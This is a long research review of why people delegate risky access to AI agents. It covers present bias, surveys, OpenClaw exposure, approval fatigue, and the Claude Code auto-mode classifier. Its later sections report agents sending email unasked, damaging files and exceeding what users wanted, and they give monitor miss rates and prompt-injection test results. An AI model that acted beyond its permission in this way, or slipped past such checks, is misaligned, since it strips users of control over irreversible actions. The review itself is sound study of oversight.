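In the two examples, the user takes the $5 benefit if her β is below 0.83 and puts off the settings if it is below 0.77. Estimates of β fall both above and below these thresholds.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025). After correcting for researchers' tendency to report the stronger results, they estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) for other rewards, such as food or relief from work. Present bias over effort was stronger than over money but weaker than over consumption. In an earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed none and 7% showed a bias towards the future. The general adult population was more present-biased than university students, who take part in many of these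 experiments.

The difference between money and effort appears within single studies too. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found very little inconsistency in choices about payments and considerably more in choices about work. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) compared 220 estimates made with one method and found that the type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, though this result weakened after correcting for selective reporting. The difference probably arises because people can save or borrow money, so the date they receive it need not affect when they enjoy it, whereas they feel the tedium of a chore while doing it.

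Choices about effort are the better guide to how people use AI agents, because users mostly save effort when they delegate and need it to protect themselves. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions of their own later choices suggested that they understood only 9–18% of their present bias and so were close to fully naive.

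Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a shorter, three-day version online, designed to measure effort and money separately. They estimated β at 0.70–0.79 for effort, while participants behaved as if they expected it to be 0.80–0.88. People therefore foresaw much of their bias, though perhaps not enough to avoid putting off the settings in the example. The final sample had only 80 people, and a simpler comparison found no statistically significant gap between their choices and their predictions.

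| Estimate | β | Delegates for $5? | Postpones the settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.938 | No | No |
| Cheung and colleagues, other rewards | 0.750 | Yes | Yes |
| Augenblick and Rabin, effort | 0.83 | Yes, barely | No |
| Cerrone and colleagues, money | 0.95–1.09 | No | No |
| Cerrone and colleagues, effort | 0.70–0.79 | Yes | At the lower end |

Estimates of β also depend on the method. Most experiments ask people many questions but carry out only one of the answers, so each answer is unlikely to count. Reddinger (2025) compared choices about work that had a 10% chance of being carried out with choices that were certain to be. The estimate of β was 0.895 with the 10% chance and 0.281 with certainty. If that result holds up, the usual methods greatly understate present bias over real chores. A user with β = 0.281 would accept an expected loss of almost $18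 for a $5 benefit. However, this is a single working paper, and 0.281 is far below the usual range.

All these estimates come from transcription tasks, payments, food and similar choices, not from decisions about AI agents. They make it plausible that an ordinary user is present-biased enough to put off going through a tedious settings page, but they don't support the idea that impatience makes people accept risks many times larger than the benefit.

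### Small risks that recur

A 0.2% chance of loss in a month comes to about 2.4% over a year and about 11% over five years, though the monthly figure sounds negligible. With the safer settings, the five-year figure is about 3%.

If the user gives her agent 40 tasks a month, the risk per task is about one in 20,000, an expected loss of ten cents. Accepting that to save five minutes is reasonable, whether for one task or for a year of them. But if she treats the ten cents as zero, she will ignore the same risk when the benefit is worth only five cents, or see no reason to change the settings. In the model, her θ is then zero for each task, and so for the year.

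Acquisti cites research on young smokers who knew that smoking was dangerous in the long run but did not grasp how the small risk of each cigarette added up. He argues that personal data is worse than cigarettes because someone can link separate disclosures, which makes the total risk greater than the sum of the individual risks. The same probably holds for connected accounts, since an attacker who has both the traveller's inbox and her calendar knows which password-reset messages to look for and when she will be on a plane.

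Expected losses add up in the same way when access outlasts its purpose. The traveller weighed a $5 benefit against a $6 expected loss from one trip. Leaving the inbox connected for a year afterwards, at $4 a month, adds $48 to that loss. A naive user ignores this when deciding whether to delegate because she expects to disconnect the inbox when she gets home. Present bias poorly explains why she doesn't. By the rule above, with a saving of $4 a month, she would put off disconnecting only if it took more than $9.33 of effort, and it takes a few clicks. She has more likely forgotten, or wants to use the agent again.

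People give rare losses too much or too little weight depending on how they learn about them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 prospect theory holds that people overweight small probabilities when given the odds, which helps explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds with people who learned them by drawing samples. In one problem, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds took the certain loss, while most who sampled took the gamble. Many in the sampling group had drawn only a few samples and had rarely or never seen the large loss.

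Users of AI agents mostly learn by sampling. If the chance of a loss is 0.2% a month, about 98 in 100 users will get through their first year without one and conclude from experience that the agent is safe. Optimism bias, the belief that one's own risk is lower than other people's, pushes in the same direction, and so does the tendency to go without insurance against natural disasters. Acquisti lists both among the reasons people neglect privacy. Stories such as the one about the agent that deleted a Meta employee's files may have the opposite effect, and a user who has just read one could easily have a θ above 1.

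People's attitudes to a risk also depend on the period over which it is stated. In a 1978 study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, people who read the chance of a serious car accident over a lifetime were more inclined to wear a seat belt than people who read the tiny chance for one journey, though both figures described the same danger. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that anyone wore a belt.

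### Five explanations and what each predicts

Present bias and underestimated risk are two of at least five reasons why someone might give an agent risky access and leave the settings alone. The loss, L, may be small to her even if it would be large to someone else. She may be resigned, believing that protecting herself would not lower p. Or she may know the risk, weigh it fully and find the agent worth it because b exceeds pL.

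All five explanations account for the same decision to delegate, but they predict different responses when conditions change. The table shows what the model predicts under each explanation alone. "Information" means accurate figures for p and L, and "compensation" means a promise by the provider to repay losses.

| Explanation | Information | Less effort | Safer default | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
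| Present bias (β below 1) | Little change, since she already knows the risk | Protects herself at once when effort falls far enough | Keeps it unless it slows down her tasks | Delegates slightly more |
| Underestimated risk (θ below 1) | Takes more care | Takes more care only if she sees some risk | Keeps it unless it slows down her tasks | Little change, since she expects no loss |
| Low value placed on the loss (small L) | Little change | Little change | Switches it off at the first inconvenience | Little change |
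| Resignation (protection seems useless) | Little change, unless it shows that protection works | Little change | Keeps it, without expecting it to help | Depends on whether she trusts the provider to pay |
| Informed acceptance (b above pL) | No change | Adopts protection that is now worth the effort | Switches it off if it costs her more than it saves | Delegates more and may take less care |

The best way to distinguish underestimated risk from the other explanations is to see how people respond to information about the risk. A safer default can reduce harm, but it is the worst test, since most users would keep one that didn't get in their way, whatever their reasons for taking the risk. Loss aversion could also make them keep it, as it may have done with the gift cards in the Pittsburgh mall.

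Present bias can lead users to switch off a safe default. If the default makes a user approve each email, switching it off benefits her immediately, and impatient people are the most likely to do so. A default that limits the agent in the background offers no immediate benefit from changing it.

Real users will fit more than one of these explanations at once. A person can underestimate the risk of prompt injection, put off the settings page and, after reading about another data breach, feel that it hardly matters. An experiment that changes only one factor can show that an explanation accounts for some of the behavior, but a weak response doesn't rule that explanation out. Better information might raise a naive procrastinator's θ from 0.5 to 1, and she might still postpone every month.

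### What would count against present bias

Angeletos and colleagues (2001) predict that present-biased people will be dissatisfied with their own choices and report a gap between their long-run goals and what they do. If users reviewed the permissions they had given their agent over a year and said they would make the same choices again, that would be evidence against present bias and for either informed acceptance or a low value placed on the loss. Researchers would need to ask people who hadn't suffered a loss, because someone who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky will often regret it too.

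A sophisticated present-biased person should also want commitment, a way of restricting her own later choices. With an agent, this might be a lock that stops her from granting new access for a month, or a fixed date on which all permissions expire. If users showed no interest in such features even when they were free, that would count against sophisticated present bias. As in Cofone's voucher experiment, it would be little evidence either way about naive users, who see no need for a lock. Laibson (2018) calls the general scarcity of demand for commitment "the commitment puzzle". Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment, so this demand is an unreliable sign of present bias even among sophisticated people.

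A better test would be to ask users whether they will review their agent's settings next month and then check whether they do. If nearly everyone who planned a review did one, naive postponement could not be common. If most didn't, present bias would be a plausible explanation, but people also change their plans because they have learned something or had a busier month than they expected. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the effort a review takes. Present-biased users should act when it takes only a few seconds, and users who still don't probably never wanted the protection very much.

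Computer security offers some evidence of this kind. Frik, Malkin and colleagues (2019), in *A Promise Is A Promise*, offered people reminders and the chance to schedule security tasks for later. Both made participants more likely to say they would install updates and turn on two-factor authentication, but no more likely to say they would set up automatic backups. In related experiments that Serge Egelman described at the Foresight Institute's *2024 Norm Hardy Prize Seminar* (2024), adding an option to delay considerably raised the share of people willing to eventually change a compromised password.

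People who refuse a chore now but agree to do it later behave as the model predicts. They may also be in the middle of something else, which is how Egelman explains why people neglect security tasks. A naive user agrees every month to do the chore later, so the useful figure is how many of the people who agreed went on to change the password.

Even clear evidence of present bias would not prove that the user was wrong to delegate. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) caution that evidence of bias in privacy decisions does not necessarily mean that people act against their best interest. In the first example, both a user with β = 0.7 and a perfectly patient user would also accept a $5 benefit against a $3 expected loss.

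## What people say about AI agents and what they do

Researchers have surveyed far more people about AI agents than they have observed using one. The surveys suggest that many people are uneasy about agents, yet usage figures suggest that millions have tried one. A few studies measure both attitudes and reactions to an agent in the same people, which makes these studies more useful for explaining why people delegate.

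### What people tell surveys

The best national survey asked about using chatbots, but not agents. In February 2026 the non-partisan Pew Research Center questioned 5,119 US adults for *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). It found that 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure. Yet 49% used a chatbot. Because 71% and 49% add up to 120%, at least 20% of adults used a chatbot and also expected AI to make their information less secure. That is at least two in five chatbot users. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, fewer than 0.5% of people named agents.

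For its *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products for consumers, defined its terms for respondents and described five possible uses of agentic AI. Depending on the use, 56% to 74% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable with it. An academic survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, also found discomfort. It reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, but that people are much less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them. A personal agent, however, makes decisions for its user, which people may mind less.

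Most other surveys come from companies with something to sell. SEON sells fraud detection, so it benefits if businesses think agents are both popular and frightening. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports SEON's survey of 2,026 US adults, in which 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task and 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested.

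The 68% is hard to believe if "agent" means a system that takes actions, since only 34% of adults in Pew's survey used even a chatbot several times a week or more. Use probably grew between the two surveys, and people who join online panels may be keener on technology than most. But Bacudo's article doesn't define "agent", and many of SEON's respondents were probably counting chatbots or voice assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every week but wouldn't give it a credit card is being consistent.

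The answers also depend on what respondents imagine. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that buys and pays autonomously. Fewer people objected when SEON asked about a purchase the user had requested. In a Visa survey of 2,065 US consumers, 23% trusted generative AI to handle such payments, while 61% would trust Visa to manage them (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). The result favors Visa, but it makes sense if people expect a card company to refund them.

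In Australia, the survey company Conjointly found that 26% of 1,442 people would consider using a personal agent and 51% would not. Conjointly sells research tools, so it gains publicity from a survey but has less at stake in the answer. *Four in five AI users now engage monthly*, by the technology research company Telsyte, reports that 27% of Australian AI users have had AI complete tasks for them. Its examples include managing an inbox and comparing products, though a chatbot can also do the latter.

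Telsyte and SEON both asked about specific kinds of access, but they asked different questions of different populations. The ranking within each column is therefore more informative than the differences between columns.

| Kind of access | US adults willing to share it (SEON) | Australians comfortable granting it (Telsyte) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 38% | 26% |
| Calendar | 34% | 32% |
| Purchase history | 34% | not given |
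| Email | not given | 24% |
| Financial information or payment methods | 15% | 12% at most |

At least twice as many Australians were comfortable giving an AI agent access to their email as to their payment methods. Present bias predicts greater comfort with email access, since people discover a fraudulent payment sooner than a copied inbox. But the same pattern could appear if people don't realise that an inbox can be used to reset their other passwords, or if they expect more help from an agent that can read their email.

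### How many people use agents anyway

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, put US downloads of Muse at 10.2 million in 40 days. It also estimated that 30% of people were still using the app seven days after installing it, and that 2.5 million used it daily. These are not Meta's own counts, and they may miss people who use Muse only on the web or in WhatsApp. They still suggest that millions of people wanted to try a personal agent and that most of them soon lost interest.

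People who stopped using the app may still be exposed, because deleting it from a phone doesn't necessarily disconnect their inbox. Sensor Tower's figures don't measure how many of them left accounts connected.

OpenClaw is a more striking case because its users had plenty of warning. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released it as free software in November 2025, at first under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. It became popular very quickly in late January 2026. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports more than 370,000 stars for it on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, so this figure measures interest rather than installations.

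OpenClaw's own security guide warned users that no set-up was perfectly secure. One of the software's maintainers wrote that it was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't know how to use a command line. In February, Microsoft's security researchers advised against running it on an ordinary personal or work computer and recommended an isolated machine instead.

Some users took precautions, such as buying a separate computer for the agent, which protects the files on their main machine but not the email account they then connect. Others left the agent's control panel reachable from the internet. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but users can change this, for example to reach the agent from elsewhere. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted roughly 1,000 reachable installations in late January and more than 21,000 by the end of the month. A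 reachable installation could still require an access token, but the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found some that required no credentials, so a stranger could have read the owner's messages and run commands on the machine.

Nobody knows how many people installed OpenClaw, so the share who left it exposed is unknown. The exposed installations are poor evidence that their owners placed little value on privacy, because leaving the control panel without a password only saves the owner a few minutes at set-up. Most of these owners probably didn't know that strangers could reach the panel, and some may have meant to secure it later.

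Present bias doesn't explain the rush to install OpenClaw very well. Early users had to work through a technical set-up before they got anything from it, and present-biased people tend to put off such work. They more likely expected large benefits or enjoyed the tinkering. Muse takes little effort to start, so its users are a better group in which to look for present bias.

### Why these totals do not prove a paradox

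Concern about AI agents and use of them can both be high in a population without anyone acting against their own views. In SEON's survey, 32% of people would share no information with an agent, and 68% used one weekly. These figures add up to 100%, so the two groups could be entirely different people.

There is some evidence of this kind of sorting. Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues surveyed 422 people for *AI is from the devil* and found that users of online chatbots generally had fewer privacy concerns than non-users. In Pew's survey, 54% of people who didn't use chatbots said concern about their personal information was a major reason they didn't. These people make up more than a quarter of all US adults, and their behavior matches their stated preferences.

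But people also stay away because they aren't interested. Even more of Pew's non-users, 60%, gave this as a major reason. When Zufferey and colleagues asked non-users to explain in their own words, most said they had no need or opportunity to use a chatbot. People can worry about a product they don't want without giving anything up, so some of the worried non-users might start using an agent if it did something useful for them.

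A download is also a weak sign of risk-taking, because someone can install Muse without connecting anything to it. Many people seem to accept help from AI when it carries little risk and refuse the rest. Search Engine Land found that 77.6% of consumers had used AI to shop in the previous six months, mostly to research products and find the best price, but that the same people were often unwilling to let it spend their money.

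To show a paradox, researchers would have to measure both attitudes and behavior in the same people and find that those who object to a particular risk also take it.

### Privacy concern and willingness to delegate

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They showed each person nine tasks from a set of 45, choosing one at random from each of nine areas of life. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, assuming it could do the whole task, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). They also rated their trust in the agent, their concern about privacy and several other things.

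People most wanted to delegate travel (average 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least wanted to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). Privacy concern was highest for mental health and personal finance.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to delegation with the others held constant. An extra point of trust was associated with 0.473 more points of delegation, but an extra point of privacy concern was associated with almost no difference (0.003 points more, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). Even at the ends of that interval, the most and least worried people would differ in delegation by less than 0.2 points.

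This looks like a privacy paradox for agents, but the result may depend on what the researchers held constant. They compared people with equal trust in the agent. If worrying about privacy makes people trust an agent less, and therefore delegate less, that comparison removes the effect. They also held constant how far people wanted the AI to take the lead, which is close to how much they want to delegate. So the result means that privacy concern adds little to a prediction that already uses these ratings, though concern could still affect delegation.

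Another result is similar to the one for worried Alipay users, who had greater demand for mini-programs. Among people willing to pay something for a one-off automated service, each extra point of privacy concern was associated with a payment about 8% higher. Perhaps people most want to hand off the tasks that involve the most sensitive information. The relationship was weaker for monthly payments and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

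These findings all concern imagined tasks, and no participant had to connect an account. The participants were also unusually favorable toward AI, with 62% holding a positive view of it.

An experiment avoids the problem with trust because the researchers decide which agent each person gets. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 450 people provide real personal information, including things they did not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a group chat about work or a family trip, with software playing the other participants.

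Some of the agents had all of the person's information, some had everything except the items marked as private, and some had none. Separately, some agents asked for approval before every message, some asked only when a second AI model detected sensitive information, and some never asked.

Among people whose agent always asked, taking away its access to the private items lowered privacy concern by 1.39 points and raised trust by 0.88 points and willingness to use the agent by 1.10 points. Concern and willingness moved in opposite directions, as they should if people act on their worries. However, participants only reported their willingness on a questionnaire after a simulated chat.

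People's concern and trust also depended on when the agent asked for approval. Among people whose agent had all their information, concern was 0.79 points lower and trust 0.49 points higher if the agent asked only about sensitive messages than if it always asked. People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages also felt more in control, although they had less control. The model used to detect sensitive information missed about 16% of the messages that contained it. People may therefore become comfortable giving an agent broad access because it appears to stop when it should.

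### People who mind but do not notice

In the same experiment, only 62.7% of the people whose agent had all their information recognised that it had revealed something they had marked as private, even though they had typed it in minutes earlier. The share was 68% when the agent asked only about sensitive messages, 62% when it always asked and 58% when it never asked, but differences this small could be due to chance.

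The earlier study of 300 people comparing their own messages with an agent's drafts shows what such oversights can lead to. Zhang and colleagues gave each participant one of six situations, such as answering a mother's question about work. Participants wrote a reply, saw an agent's version and said which they preferred. The researchers had not yet mentioned privacy. They then listed the sensitive details in the agent's draft and asked how harmful it would be to reveal each one.

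Nearly half of participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's draft to their own or thought both were good. If participants had sent the drafts they preferred, harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% to 38.4%, or to 55.0% if everyone who liked both had sent the agent's. One man chose the agent's reply because it was well structured and gave specific details about his job. It also contained confidential work information that he had left out of his own reply and later rated as very harmful to reveal.

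These people had already written their own message, so choosing the agent's draft saved them no work. Without that immediate convenience to weigh against a later loss, present bias can't easily explain their choice. They liked the agent's writing and didn't notice that it revealed sensitive details. Before seeing the draft, 15.3% of participants mentioned privacy when explaining their concerns about the agent, compared with 36.7% after the researchers had pointed out those details.

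Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose drafts that contained every sensitive detail in the scenario, and the AI models that wrote them are now old, so the 55.0% is not an estimate of how often agents leak secrets. The participants were also reading about invented jobs and families. Only 5.7% of them had used an agent, and people with more practice might read drafts more or less carefully.

People can be quite particular about what an agent reveals when the details are easy to see. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 169 people judged nine versions of a message in each of about ten situations. The versions ranged from vague to very detailed and from anonymous to naming the person concerned, and the researchers highlighted the details and names. Half imagined a person sending the message, and half imagined that person's AI agent sending it automatically.

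Overall, people were not significantly less willing to accept messages from an agent. For messages about the sender's own life, estimated willingness was lower with an agent, but the difference narrowly missed significance, so a larger study might find an effect. People were clearly less tolerant of identifying details, such as names, when an agent sent the message, whether the information was about the sender or someone else.

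The change was largest among people who imagined receiving the message. When the message was about the sender and included identifying details, the share who accepted it fell by 28 to 30 percentage points if an agent had sent it. Acceptance did not change significantly among people whose own secrets someone else was sharing. An agent can therefore make its user's contacts uncomfortable with a message they would have accepted from the user, and the user may never find out.

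The Guo and Zhang studies share several authors and recruited participants from the same website, so they are not fully independent. Together they suggest that people have preferences about what an agent reveals, but often don't apply them when nobody points out the relevant sentence.

### Regret after an agent acts

Pochampally, An and Chen watched 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw. Most had a little experience with tools that act for the user, but none had used OpenClaw before. In sessions of about 45 minutes, the students gave it five tasks, using made-up files and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

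| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out in every column. The agent sent it without showing the student a preview, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. Students wanted to give approval more for the email than for each of the four other tasks, and the differences were large and statistically significant. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with three of those four tasks.

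Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, meaning that the agent did the job competently but the user wishes it had asked first. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction with the schedule, when they were surprised to find that the agent had created a file.

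The email task also had the lowest success rating, so trust may have fallen partly because the email was worse. Pochampally and colleagues argue that errors were not the main cause, and the students' comments support this, but the ratings can't separate the effect of errors from that of other causes. The email also reached another person, couldn't be taken back by the agent, and was the only task with a social side. The participants were twenty computer science students, a small and unusual group.

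Their reaction contrasts with what people say about imagined agents. Communication was one of the areas Wheeler's participants most wanted to delegate, and in 25.3% of their answers about it, they wanted the AI to do the entire task. When they described in their own words how the AI should work, they explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did in only 8.8% of answers across all areas. The tasks were different, but it seems that people may not think to ask for a preview until an agent has acted without one.

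The students' regret probably isn't a sign of present bias, although regret could be one, as discussed in the previous section. They felt it within minutes, before any delayed loss could occur, and they had delegated because the researchers told them to. They had either misjudged what the agent would do or not thought about it until the agent had done it.

Eighteen of the 20 students thought OpenClaw was riskier than a normal chatbot, and 14 thought it was more capable. On average, the students agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use such an agent in future with the right safeguards.

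Shoppers' experiences are similarly mixed. Chain Store Age's *Survey* describes a survey by the advertising agency Horizon Media in which 90% of shoppers were satisfied with AI-assisted shopping overall, but shoppers reported negative experiences with AI-automated purchases 40% of the time. A bad purchase doesn't necessarily make someone regret delegating, since a person who gets one wrong pair of shoes but saves ten hours may happily do it again.

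### Which explanations fit the evidence

Underestimated risk is the best-supported explanation in the model, but only in a narrow form. People overlook the particular risk in front of them, such as a sentence in a draft or an email about to go out. They don't seem to think AI is safe in general, since most say in surveys that it isn't. The same person can have a θ well above zero when a pollster asks about AI and almost zero when she approves a message. This would also explain why a general measure of concern predicts so little.

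The evidence suggests that people who chose a draft and then rated its contents as harmful did not simply place a low value on the loss. That explanation is harder to rule out for the many people who never had to rate anything.

Informed acceptance fits people who let AI compare prices but don't give it their card details, because they take a limited risk for a clear benefit. It may also fit some OpenClaw users, particularly those who bought a separate computer for the agent.

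Present bias and resignation remain largely untested. None of these studies varied how soon a loss would arrive or how much effort protection took, and none followed people long enough to see whether they put off changing their settings. Nor did they test whether people avoid protecting themselves because they think it is useless. Seven in ten Muse users had gone within a week, which would suggest procrastination if they had connected accounts and meant to disconnect them but never did.

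Meta and OpenAI have records of which accounts each user has connected to the agent and when the user last gave it a task. Surveying the same users and matching their answers to those records, as Chen and colleagues did at Alipay, would show whether worried people connect fewer accounts. If the companies also offered some of these users a one-tap way to disconnect everything, the response would show how much unused access remains because disconnecting takes effort and how much remains because people want to keep it.

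## Permission prompts and how attention to them fades

The Virginia Tech students wished their agent had asked before emailing a professor. A permission prompt lets the user stop an action before the agent takes it, but it protects her only if she reads it. The more prompts she sees, the less likely she is to read the next one, a decline usually called approval fatigue.

### How approving becomes automatic

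Suppose the traveller's agent asked her before every step. To book Lisbon, it might ask to open the invitation, search for flights, load an airline's page, fill in her name, and so on, for thirty or forty prompts. Each one takes her a few seconds. Almost all the requests are harmless, so reading them carefully almost never changes her answer. Approving immediately clears the box and moves the booking forward, while refusing stops the work and leaves her to find another way. Before long she approves the prompts without reading them.

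Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published most of the data on this subject. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its researchers had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's developer interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That figure includes ordinary actions such as emailing a customer, so the dangerous share is probably much smaller.

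As with other rare losses, users learn little from experience about what share of prompts are dangerous. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, about 90% of people who have approved 1,000 prompts have never seen a dangerous one.

### The planted command

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve many of these actions by default. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for most individual and small-team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions, lets safe ones through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

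Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

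The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's head-to-head counts make it possible to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the check flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

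Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue predicts the testers' decline, but the decline accounts for only a small part of their failure to stop dangerous commands. Had they stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of them.

Why they did so badly from the beginning is less clear. Some may have brought the habit with them from other software. Others may not have understood the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives some support to this second explanation. It traces 105 of the reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. A prompt may show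 a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, for example, but not the script's contents. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often users approve such commands safely.

The test environment is a third possibility. The testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a programmer with a year's work on her computer.

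Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, the fall from 17% to 5% could mean that they got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or that they refused fewer commands of every kind. And if the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

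Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. A sixfold gap is too large for modest bias to explain, but the 89% may be too favorable, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier and more candid *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harder test, in which the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

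Three further tests compared auto mode with the alternatives or tried to defeat it:

- Anthropic re-examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.
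- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic had strengthened the check in response, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.
- Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of that resistance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from its own automated reviewer, which reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

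### What users do with real prompts

Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of the test environment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules allowed practically any command. About 62% of users had switched off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

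The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a user who judges every request correctly will approve 99% of them, and one who approves 97% is slightly too cautious. The planted command is better evidence because the correct response to it was known.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting a large piece of work, so they evidently read them. A plan comes at a natural pause, covers many later actions and is written in ordinary language, and a minute spent reading it can save an hour of wasted work. But people reject plans mostly because they want something done another way, which takes a different kind of judgement from spotting a dangerous command.

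Experience changes how people supervise the agent. The February study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of those sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

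Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible for programmers, who can test the finished code and undo most mistakes. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, and that the change may be slower or look different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

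However, the interruptions are poor evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a harmful action isn't among the common reasons. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because an agent that never stops to ask gives them more to interrupt. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

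People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen users. Some may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case the rise from 20% to 40% overstates how much individual users change.

### Careless habit or sensible learning

A user may stop reading permission prompts out of a habit she wouldn't endorse, or because she has learned that reading them isn't worth the time. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made the best-known case for the second explanation in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that ignoring security advice is usually a sound economic choice, because following it takes everyone some effort every day to spare a few people an occasional loss.

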